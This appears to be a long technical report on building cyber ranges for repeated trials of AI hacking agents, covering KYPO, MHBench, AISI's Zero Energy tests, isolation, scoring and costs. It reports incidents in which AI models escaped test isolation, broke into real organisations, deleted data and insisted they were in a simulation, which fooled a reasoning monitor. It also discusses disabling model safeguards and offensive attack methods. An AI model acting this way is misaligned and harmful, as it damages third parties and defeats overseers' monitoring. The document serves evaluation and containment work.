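The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The title refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage.

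The two Astra models now have similar success rates but still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as its predecessor. A range without a planted attack route has no ready-made list of steps, which makes partial progress harder to score. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, though AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

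AISI observed the models going beyond known attacks by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Range designers therefore can't assume that an agent will use only the tools they install.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. The runs therefore show what the models can do after an attacker has gained some access to a company, but not whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

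The comparison between the three models should still be valid despite the mistake, as long as all of them had the same extra access. Repeating the runs could not have exposed the mistake, because twelve runs on copies with the same error are as consistent as twelve runs on correct copies. Someone has to check the starting point directly to find it.

AISI left GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt out of the success rate because an unrelated infrastructure fault ended it early. That is reasonable, but an operator who decides after each run whether a fault was to blame could easily discard more failures than successes. It is safer to write the rule for excluding runs before the runs begin.

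Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so a member of the public would not get the same help from the released versions.

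Another evaluator's results suggest that a single range can exaggerate the difference in ability between two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on a set of complete attack scenarios. On Zero Energy, the same models scored zero and 100 per cent. Both results show a large improvement, but the gap was wider on Zero Energy because its difficulty happened to fall between the two models' abilities.

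AISI must have run several copies of the range at once when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Those four days have only 96 hours, and the median and fastest times imply that the 12 runs took more than 120 hours in total. On a single copy, 11 runs at GPT-6 Astra's median time would have taken almost 20 days.

### MHBench, a public set of networks

Carnegie Mellon University's MHBench is closer to something other research groups could reuse. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) describe 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts each, based on reports of real attacks, standard company layouts and earlier research. They have published the networks and the code.

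One MHBench network is based on the 2017 break-in at the American credit agency Equifax. The attackers entered through public web servers, found passwords stored as plain text on one of them, and used these to reach databases they could not have attacked directly. MHBench tests whether an AI agent can likewise use each machine it controls to reach the next.

Singer and colleagues first tried existing attack systems on ten of the networks, running the fully automatic ones five times on each. Almost all the systems failed. In the best system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ordinary commands, using instructions that an expert had helped prepare. Systems of this kind carried out only 1 to 30 per cent of the necessary tasks correctly, depending on the language model. The agents pursued irrelevant leads, got commands wrong, and filled their memory of the attack with output they no longer needed.

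In the team's own system, Incalmo, the language model chooses a task such as "scan this network" or "infect this host", and specialised programs produce the commands, much as Cryton does in AI-Dojo. With the same Sonnet 4 model, Incalmo acquired at least one important machine or item of data in 37 of the 40 networks, while the best existing system did so in three. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model usage.

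The program around the model made far more difference here than many model upgrades would. Incalmo could also complete attacks in most of the networks with a smaller language model. A cyber range result therefore applies to a particular combination of model and program, and researchers have to record both.

Build time matters more when attacks are short. A 20-minute build adds little to a 15-hour attack on Zero Energy but more than doubles the total time for MHBench's fastest attacks.

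Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that MHBench runs on OpenStack, the same cloud software as KYPO CRP. They used MHBench to test a newer agent based on CAI, an open-source attack system that had failed in the Carnegie Mellon tests. With 60 minutes per session, the agent captured 67 of 164 flags (41 per cent) across eight networks. It solved all the small and medium-sized networks.

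The newer agent was not necessarily worse than Incalmo, because the two studies measured success differently. Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if the attacker obtained any important asset, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted every flag. An agent that took one flag out of 20 in each of 40 networks would score 100 per cent by the first measure and 5 per cent by the second. Results from the same networks are comparable only if researchers also use the same scoring method and time limit.

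### Who can test, and what others can check

Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's strongest models of the time because safeguards in the public service stopped the models from carrying out attacks. AISI avoided this problem by testing model versions with the safeguards disabled. A university with a good range may still be unable to test the most capable agents on it unless their developers cooperate or the university uses open models.

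A survey of the field, *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), finds that networks like MHBench's are fairly expensive to build and maintain, and considers them too small and static to support conclusions about large company networks. Sharing them would spread the cost but would not make them larger or less static.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers another open set of ranges. In June 2026, it reported that the same agent's results varied greatly from run to run and that agents struggled with long attacks after the first break-in. It also concluded that current systems were far from reliable attackers, but the Zero Energy runs have since made that conclusion out of date. The variation it found is still a good reason to repeat runs.

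Companies also rent out ranges. Hack The Box, best known for its online hacking exercises, sells a service called AI Range for testing AI agents. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested their agent in the company's older PRO Labs, which were made for people. It captured all five flags in one lab in 77 minutes, and 52 per cent of the 27 flags in another, a network of 15 machines. Customers cannot look inside the hosts in these labs or install their own defending agents, so the researchers had to run their other experiments elsewhere.

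SpecterOps sells a more complete service and, in *Cyber Ranges for AI*, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, hosting, and enough simultaneous copies for AI testing. A research group that uses the service doesn't have to maintain a cloud, but it depends on SpecterOps to keep the same scenario available for a later comparison.

If the solution to a range is public, a model may have read it during training, or an agent may find it online during a run. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents retrieve published solutions to exercises. Keeping the range private avoids this, but then outsiders cannot repeat the test. One compromise is to publish some networks so that others can check the method, and keep similar ones private for measurement.

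### Adding AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ordinary ranges will soon be too easy because their networks never react. They added AI agents that strengthen the machines, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack, and called the result a dynamic cyber range.

They tried three ways to place the defenders. In the cheapest, one agent guarded a single machine on an important route through the network. In another, every machine had its own agent, and the agents did not coordinate. In the third, one agent had administrator access to all the machines from a central management host, so it could apply the same protection everywhere.

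On two MHBench networks, with six and 30 hosts, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. The team then used private scenarios from the company CYBER RANGES. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker controlled all 16 hosts without the defender and none with it. In a corporate scenario, which was harder to protect, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of compromised hosts by 45 per cent, from 11 of 13 to about six.

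A smaller defending model did as well as the leading one on the MHBench networks. In the company scenario, it detected the attacker ten times sooner but failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker therefore took 11 of the 13 hosts, as many as with no defender.

Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the smaller defending model, and others work for CYBER RANGES, so both companies have an interest in the results. The drop from every flag to none is still too large to dismiss, particularly since other researchers can obtain the MHBench networks and repeat the test.

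The claim that defenders will keep ranges difficult is less convincing. The argument is that attackers and defenders both improve with each new model, so neither gets too far ahead. But researchers learn as little from an attacker that never captures a flag as from one that captures all of them. Replacing the defender also changes the difficulty, so an attacker's score from June can't be compared with one from December against a different defender. Researchers could keep an old defender unchanged for comparisons over time and add a current one to make the test more realistic.

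### An open connection to the internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations when isolation failed during its tests. In September, it published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

All four happened in environments built by the same outside partner. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises with a fictional story and a target machine. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Seven runs were involved, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

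In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation despite clear evidence that they were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica, and stopped when it discovered its error. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after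 trying and failing to abandon its task.

Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It also believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both conclusions matter to range operators, who control the isolation but not how the models behave.

Telling the models that they had no internet access did not block access as a firewall would, and it may have made matters worse by giving them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The operator also has to retest the outside connection after every build, because an earlier successful test does not prove that the new copy is closed.

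Anthropic didn't find the January 2026 Opus 4.6 incident until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity. A range that recorded every attempt to contact an outside address could have raised an alarm within seconds, without anyone having to interpret the model's reasoning.

That independence matters because Anthropic found that a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident. The model insisted in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. Other monitors, which can block actions while a model is working, caught such behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests.

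Newer models have improved, but they still need to be isolated. In a simulated version of the faulty exercise, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Invented companies also need names and addresses that belong to nobody. The first KYPO platform let exercise authors use public addresses that other organisations own, which is harmless as long as no traffic can leave the sandbox. If the sandbox is connected to the internet by mistake, an agent that follows its instructions exactly will attack the organisation that owns the address. Internet standards reserve domain names ending in ".test" for such purposes, and a few address ranges for examples in documentation.

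Closing an accidental gap would not prevent every failure. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a supposedly isolated test environment. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model's internet access in that test was intentional. Operators therefore also have to keep the software that separates the sandboxes up to date, and should allow internet access only when a test requires it.

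Most tests can run without internet access. AISI kept the internet switched off throughout the Zero Energy runs, and the models built the tools they lacked. The language model often runs on its developer's servers, in which case the test needs some outside connection. The operator can place the program that contacts the model outside the sandbox and let it send commands in through one controlled route, so the machines under attack need no route out.

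### Requirements for a range

Together, these cases imply the following requirements for a range that tests AI intrusion agents. Nearly all of them apply to any range, public or private, whether it uses virtual machines or containers.

| Requirement | How an operator can check or meet it |
|---|---|
| A known starting point | Before the first run, list every machine and account that the agent can reach from its foothold |
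| A clean copy for every run | Run the same checks on each new copy and reject any that differ |
| Room for parallel runs | Measure performance while agents attack all the copies at once |
| A fixed budget and a rule for faulty runs | Write down the limits on time and tokens, and the reasons for discarding a run, before testing begins |
| An exact record of the agent | Save the model version, the surrounding program, the instructions and the settings |
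| Progress measures short of the goal | Use milestones where the route is known, and otherwise record which machines the agent controls and when |
| Several levels of difficulty | Include networks that strong agents sometimes fail and weak agents sometimes solve |
| A stable opponent, if there is one | Keep the defending agent's version fixed for all the runs in a comparison |
| No route to outside systems | Try to connect from every machine after each build, and block the traffic outside the machines that the agent can control |
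| Targets that do not exist elsewhere | Use reserved names, and addresses that belong to no outside organisation |
| An independent alarm and a way to stop | Trigger a forbidden connection on purpose and confirm that the run ends |

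## Whether the platform could serve repeated trials of AI agents

Research groups could share a cyber range by installing the same code on their own servers, building the same scenarios, or sending their agents to one hosted facility. KYPO CRP and its successor, the CyberRangeCZ Platform, are strongest on shared code. Their scenario format is good, but little content exists in it for this purpose. Most of a hosted facility for AI evaluators would still have to be created.

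### Code, scenarios and a hosted facility

Documents show that Masaryk University publishes the platform's source code and documentation under the MIT licence, and that several outside organisations have installed the full platform. A group starting today should probably choose the CyberRangeCZ Platform, because the developers no longer work on KYPO CRP and a range that holds capable attackers needs security fixes. It is only an inference that two groups with the same code would get comparable results, since their clouds may differ in speed, firewall rules and stored images. To check, they would need to run the same scripted attack on both installations and compare the outcomes.

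KYPO has a documented format for shared scenarios, which instructors elsewhere in Europe have used. But the existing trainings are designed to teach people, and nobody seems to have published a set of KYPO networks for testing AI agents.

Existing networks might fill the gap. Singer and colleagues set up MHBench, their 40 public test networks, with Python and Ansible on OpenStack. The Ansible tasks could probably move into KYPO provisioning definitions with modest changes, but someone would have to write topology files to replace the Python that lays out the networks. Collections of vulnerable programs in containers are another source, since KYPO hosts can run containers. Using them would not save much memory, though, since Masaryk University tested two containers on a host that, judging by the name of its hardware setting, had four processors and 8 GB of memory.

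Masaryk University advertises "KYPO as a service", which lets customers pay to hold a training on the university's server. e-INFRA CZ's *Cybersecurity platform* recommends running KYPO on MetaCentrum, the Czech research cloud, because programs can create machines, networks and firewall rules there on request. Neither source mentions AI agents, or several evaluators who want to keep secrets from each other.

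Secrecy would be a problem. Beuran and colleagues note that a KYPO administrator has the powers of the other three user roles. The facility's staff could therefore presumably read every evaluator's scenarios and results. A company with an unreleased model might accept that under a contract, but a separate installation for each evaluator would be safer. The evaluators would then share the servers and staff, and perhaps a public set of scenarios.

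### Eight needs

The middle column of this table lists what the developers or users have described. The last column is inference.

| Need | Documented | Probably still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identical fresh start | New sandboxes from one version of the text files | Pinned software and a test of each copy |
| Parallel runs | Pools, and 30 small sandboxes on one server | A long test with agents attacking in all of them |
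| Access without a browser | SSH settings and keys for each sandbox | A script that fetches them and starts the agent |
| Scoring by milestones | Tasks with stored answers | A checker that accepts milestones in any order |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Central copies of typed commands | A full record made outside the sandbox |
| Blocked internet access | Only the management node connects to the outside | A firewall block, tested after every build |
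| Active defenders | A manual workaround for a second player | Lasting access for the defender and checks on services |
| Human results | Command records from student trainings | Professionals' results on harder networks |

All of the gaps look possible to close. A competent team could probably write the missing scripts in weeks, but proving that the isolation holds against a strong agent would take longer.

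### Does the planted attack work?

A network may build without errors but still be impossible to attack in the intended way. A recent project gives some idea of how often this happens.

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to assemble networks from programs with known flaws. An agent first attacked each program alone and recorded what the break-in required and what it gave the attacker. A second stage placed three flawed programs in a row, one in each layer of an invented company's network, so that each break-in gave the attacker what the next one required. For instance, a flaw that only lets the attacker read files cannot come before an attack that has to run commands.

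These checks left 1,840 candidate networks. Another agent, given working instructions for each individual attack, then tried to complete the whole route through each network. It succeeded in 1,148 (62 per cent). Some combinations failed because of problems that were not apparent in any single program, such as a missing tool on the captured machine or a network rule that blocked the connection back to the attacker. Others may have been sound networks that the agent could not finish within its one-hour limit.

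People who write KYPO sandbox definitions usually design the network by hand and try it themselves, so their networks should fail much less often. A definition can still break when a package changes. Before a batch of runs, the operator should build one extra sandbox, carry out the complete attack in it and delete it. In the other copies, the operator should only check that every service responds, because a full attack would leave traces.

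Long runs add another difficulty. *Use Cases*, in the KYPO documentation, describes simultaneous trainings for "tens and hundreds" of participants, but Masaryk University meant classes, which usually last a couple of hours. *AEGIS* (2026) describes three runs each of two AI tools on 46 machines from a real defence exercise's network. Infrastructure problems stopped the runs after 2 to 5.5 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had similar trouble on a commercial range, where lost VPN connections and stalled tools ended eight of one model's ten runs when it had found almost nothing. Neither case involved KYPO, but they suggest that an operator should leave agents running overnight in a full pool before using it for an experiment.

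### An agent at the command line

An AI agent can work in KYPO without using the web portal. According to Masaryk University's *Sandbox Access*, the portal provides a ZIP file with an SSH key pair and a settings file. The settings route the connection through the platform's proxy and the sandbox's management node to the chosen host. The program that runs the agent needs only the settings file and the host's name to connect.

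Whoever creates the sandbox has to prepare for this by opening at least one network to users and applying a ready-made Ansible role, `kypo-user-access`, to the hosts on it. A trainee downloads the ZIP file from a page of the training. Anyone running hundreds of trials would want a script to download it through the platform's API.

Instructors can download a different file, which contains settings for every sandbox in the pool and a single management key that all the sandboxes share. Using this file for agents would require only one download for the whole batch, but an agent that read the key could log in to every machine in the pool, including those in sandboxes where other agents were working. The operator should give agents only the user files and store the management key where agents cannot reach it.

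As noted in the description of the sandbox's isolation, the management network could serve as a shortcut between hosts. According to Masaryk University's FAQ, a provisioning definition can block this network completely, but doing so locks out the organisers. It would also cut off the command log, which is sent over the same network. A better compromise would probably be a rule on each host that accepts management traffic only from the management node. An agent could change that rule on a host it had already taken over, but its next target would still refuse the connection.

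### Milestones and records

The tasks of a linear KYPO training are already something like milestones. Their fixed order suits a lesson, but an agent may reach the database without touching the web server that the training's author expected it to capture first. It then could not submit the database's flag until it had submitted the web server's.

The easiest solution is to leave the portal's tasks out of the experiment. The author places a secret string on each important machine, and a program outside the sandbox searches the agent's output for those strings and records when each appears. Jiang and colleagues also put a private objective on each vulnerable machine and checked it with a separate program. Of the runs that captured the first machine, 24.5 to 47 per cent did not complete the rest of the route.

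KYPO's task texts would also give an agent too much help. In the *Secret Laboratory* task that Vykopal and colleagues published, for example, the text tells the trainee the server's address and the first letter of the vulnerable program's name. These details help trainees learn, but an evaluator may want to know whether an agent can find the server without being given its address.

The proxy and the management node can record when an SSH connection opens, but not what is sent over it, because the traffic is encrypted. The transcript kept by the agent's program is fuller than KYPO's command log, which an agent with administrator rights can stop. However, the transcript would miss what a script does when the agent leaves it running on a captured machine. To see that, the operator would have to record network traffic in the cloud's own switches, which the agent can't reach.

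### Closing the internet connection

In August 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs at AISI, all with open internet access. A KYPO sandbox probably also has open internet access unless the operator blocks it. The university's laptop tool works in a similar way. Masaryk University's *Resolve "Use kypo-topology-definition 0.5.0"*, a record of a code change, states that all hosts reach the internet through a router, or directly if the sandbox has only one host.

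Blocking internet access while Ansible is still downloading software will break the build. Without a local mirror, the operator has to wait for the build to finish, close the route in the cloud's firewall, and check from every host that it is closed before starting the agent. The agent's program can stay outside the sandbox and send commands in through KYPO's proxy.

### A defender in the same sandbox

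The platform is poorly suited to trials with an active defender. The portal cannot share a sandbox between players, but Masaryk University's *Sharing sandbox between two players* describes a workaround for a game between an attacker and a defender. The author adds a hidden host for the second player, who copies a login token from the browser and uses it to request a link to that host's console. The token expires after two hours, so a ten-hour run would need five tokens.

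Beuran and colleagues, by contrast, say that KYPO has features for forming teams and assigning attacking and defending roles. They may mean exercises that the university's staff organise, or trainees who share a sandbox on the same side.

A defending AI agent would do better with the management access that instructors use, which has no such time limit and reaches every machine. Because the key is shared, each sandbox used this way should have its own pool.

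The operator would also need to check that the defended network still works. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues placed AI defenders on MHBench's 30-host network, the defenders in the two most successful arrangements stopped the attacker from taking any flags by setting the firewalls to reject all traffic, which made every server unreachable. Cyber Czech's scoring would have penalised them as soon as the monitor found the services down, but KYPO CRP has no equivalent ready for use.

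The paper also reports the size of the improvement inconsistently. Its summary says that the attacker went from capturing all the flags to capturing none on this network, but its detailed results show that the attacker captured only 20 of 30 without a defender.

### Human results

Unlike many newer ranges, KYPO has published records of the commands students entered during its trainings, so an evaluator could compare an agent's work with theirs on the same tasks. The best agents would probably complete nearly all of these exercises, since they now take over networks that specialists have tried to secure, and the comparison would mainly show how directly they reach the goal. The records would be more useful for evaluating small open models, which fail more often.

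Measuring how long people take on harder networks would require professionals. AISI estimates that a person would take 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, so testing that with ten experts would take about 200 working hours. Masaryk University knows many suitable people through its exercises, which might make recruitment easier, but somebody would still have to pay them.

### Ninety-six runs on one server

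Suppose a research group wants to know how often an agent can take over a particular network. It expects a success rate of about 50 per cent and wants an estimate within 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the group repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 per cent of its estimates would fall within 10 points of the true rate. The number of runs is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96

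Here p is the expected success rate, m is the margin, and 1.96 comes from the normal distribution at 95 per cent confidence. Ten runs, a common number in published tests, would give a margin of about 31 points. A margin of 5 points would take 384 runs.

The group has one server with 128 GB of memory, the amount Masaryk University recommends for regular use. Each sandbox takes 40 GB, with 8 GB for the attack machine and 2 GB each for 15 other machines and a management node. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used an attack machine of the same size on a commercial range. The server can hold three sandboxes at once. If each run lasts 10 hours, the group needs 32 rounds, which take 320 hours, or a little over 13 days.

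The next table shows how the time for 96 runs changes with the size of the sandbox and the number of identical servers.

| Memory per sandbox | Sandboxes per server | One server | Four servers | Ten servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 30 | 40 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 20 GB | 6 | 160 hours | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| 40 GB | 3 | 320 hours | 80 hours | 40 hours |
| 60 GB | 2 | 480 hours | 120 hours | 50 hours |
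| 120 GB | 1 | 960 hours | 240 hours | 100 hours |

The 4 GB row matches the small sandboxes that Bokri built at Cylab. The much larger exercise network in *AEGIS* would need 166 GB if its 37 Windows machines had 4 GB each and the other nine had 2 GB, so it would not fit on this server.

These times are optimistic because every row leaves only 8 GB for OpenStack and the server's own operating system, which is very little. With two 40 GB sandboxes instead of three, the experiment takes 480 hours. Processors may run short too. If the attack machine has two virtual processors and the others have one each, three sandboxes need 54, but the recommended server has 16 cores. That may be fine while most machines are idle, but three agents cracking passwords at the same time would slow each other down.

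Technical faults add more time. If one run in ten fails, the group has to start about 107 runs to get 96 good ones, which takes 36 rounds. Twenty minutes of building per round would add about 11 hours to the original 320.

Comparing two agents takes many more runs, because both success rates are uncertain. To estimate the difference between them within 10 points, the group needs about 192 runs of each, or 384 in total. These would take 1,280 hours, or nearly eight weeks, on one server, so a second or third server would be a reasonable purchase. At $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, model usage alone would cost about $16,000 for 96 runs and twice that for 192.

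All these runs would describe one network. An agent might happen to know the flaw in that network very well and do badly elsewhere. If the group cares about networks of this general kind, it should spread its runs over several of them. The variance of the estimated average is then roughly:

s²/k + (0.25 − s²)/n

In this formula, k is the number of networks, n is the total number of runs, and s is the standard deviation of the agent's success rate across networks. If the average success rate is 50 per cent and s is 30 points, 96 runs on one network would give a margin of 59 points for the average across networks, which is almost useless. Four runs on each of 24 networks would reduce the margin to 14 points, and one run on each of 96 networks would reduce it to 10. All three options take the same amount of server time, but using more networks means more work for whoever writes and tests them.

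### Public scenarios and their risks

The strongest reason to publish those networks is that other people can find mistakes in them. An outsider could notice that an agent starts with too much access, or that a flag is readable from the wrong machine. Other groups can also rerun the test years later, which is impossible if the only copy belongs to a company that stops offering it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that Hack The Box discontinued Battlegrounds, a service on which earlier researchers had tested attacking and defending agents, so nobody can now repeat those tests.

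But agents can use public solutions. In one run on a Hack The Box lab, a team of agents reached 19 of 27 flags. The researchers found that the team had looked up published solutions, so they threw out five flags and accepted the other 14. They could detect this because the agents searched during the run. If a model had read the same solutions in training, its transcript might have shown only an unusually good first guess.

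KYPO's automatically varied answers stop an agent from submitting a flag it has memorised, but the vulnerable program and the route through the network stay the same. An agent that remembers the method therefore has little left to work out.

Public ranges can also help people train attack agents. Training by trial and error needs a place to practise and an automatic signal of success, and a cyber range with flags provides both. Jiang and colleagues collected 5,541 records of attacks on their networks, with the successful steps marked, and propose using them to train future attack agents. Evaluators and defenders could use such data, but so could criminals, especially those who want to improve an open model whose use no company monitors.

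A few public KYPO scenarios would probably add little harm. The flaws in *RangeFactory* came from public collections, and the system took an average of 16.2 minutes to set up a candidate network and try the attack once. At that speed, one installation could work through all 1,840 candidates in three weeks. Anyone able to train an attack agent is unlikely to depend on teaching material from Masaryk University. A large library of tested networks that included successful attacks would be riskier, and its owners should think hard before publishing the attack records.

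Evaluators often address both problems by publishing the format, the scoring rules and a few practice networks, and keeping the test networks private. KYPO's text definitions suit this arrangement well. Evaluators could also vary the tests. Singer and colleagues used a program to generate the layouts of 30 of their 40 networks, and Jiang and colleagues placed each attack route in four company networks of different sizes.

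This is the best option available, but it has drawbacks. Variation changes the difficulty, so all the agents in a comparison should face the same set of variants. Outsiders also have to trust a test they cannot see. The evaluators can reduce that problem by publishing a checksum of the private files before the test and the files themselves after they retire the network. Outsiders can then confirm that nobody altered the files in between, but a second evaluator would have to inspect the network under a confidentiality agreement to check whether the test was any good.

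Private networks also become less useful as tests with repeated use. When a model runs on its developer's servers, every command and reply passes through them, so the developer could reconstruct much of the network from a few successful runs. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping those records or training on them, but the evaluator would still be wise to retire a network after a while and have a replacement ready.

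### Lighter tools for AI evaluation

A group that only wants to test AI agents may not need KYPO. Inspect, a toolkit that AISI released as open source in May 2024, was designed for AI evaluations. It runs the model, gives it tools and scores the result. A KYPO operator would have to write or borrow code to do this.

Inspect can place the agent in several kinds of sandbox. AISI offers plug-ins for Docker Compose, which starts a group of containers on one computer, and for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many. A third plug-in uses virtual machines on Proxmox, an open-source virtualisation system. AISI recommends this plug-in for high-risk tests because virtual machines are better isolated. It also lets Inspect users run full operating systems without an OpenStack cloud.

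The choice of sandbox affects safety. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a ready-made set of hacking challenges, uses Kubernetes by default because it can limit which internet domains an agent reaches. The Docker version has unrestricted network access, and users must confirm that they accept the risk before it will start. KYPO, a platform for students, has no comparable warning for AI agents.

AISI has used Inspect Cyber, an add-on to Inspect, for tests that range from simple challenges to imitations of company networks and critical infrastructure. AISI's list of extensions includes tools from other organisations for searching and analysing agents' transcripts, so a newcomer can reuse a good deal of existing work.

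For a few machines running Linux, Inspect with containers is the obvious choice. For larger networks the choice is less clear, because KYPO has a documented format for routers, networks and hidden hosts, a way to build whole pools, and a portal where people can attempt the same tasks as agents. KYPO makes most sense for a university that already runs it for teaching, or for a study that compares agents with people.

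Inspect and KYPO could also work together through an Inspect plug-in that requests a KYPO sandbox, sends the agent's commands over SSH and deletes the sandbox afterwards. Inspect would handle the agent and the scoring, and KYPO would supply the network. Writing the plug-in looks like a fairly small programming project, and it would probably help AI researchers more than adding agent features to KYPO's portal.

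### Who would maintain it and pay

The server is one of the smaller expenses. A shared range also needs an OpenStack administrator, people to write scenarios that replace old ones, and someone on call day and night in case an agent does something alarming. AISI and a specialist company took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, which is a single network. Beuran and colleagues advise that training platforms should undergo security and penetration tests. For a range that holds strong AI agents, these tests would have to continue, because each new model may find an escape route that the last one missed.

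Universities could supply the first version. Masaryk University has the experience, and a research cloud such as MetaCentrum might provide the computing power. But the cloud's operators might reasonably refuse to run an attack agent on servers that also hold other researchers' work. Relying on grants is another weakness because they end, and the foundation that the university planned in 2023 does not seem to exist.

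Government institutes have a clearer reason to pay because they need the results, but their best ranges may have to stay secret, and one government's institute might not want to send its tests to a facility in another country. AI companies could easily afford the whole cost, but a range that depended on one company would have trouble publishing a result that embarrassed that company.

A yearly fee from several evaluators would spread that dependence. The fee could cover staff, repairs and new scenarios. Each evaluator would pay separately for its own runs, so that one group's large experiment did not use up everyone's budget. The evaluators would need to agree in advance on who may see a private network, who can stop a run, and whether the operator's insurance covers the damage if an agent gets out.
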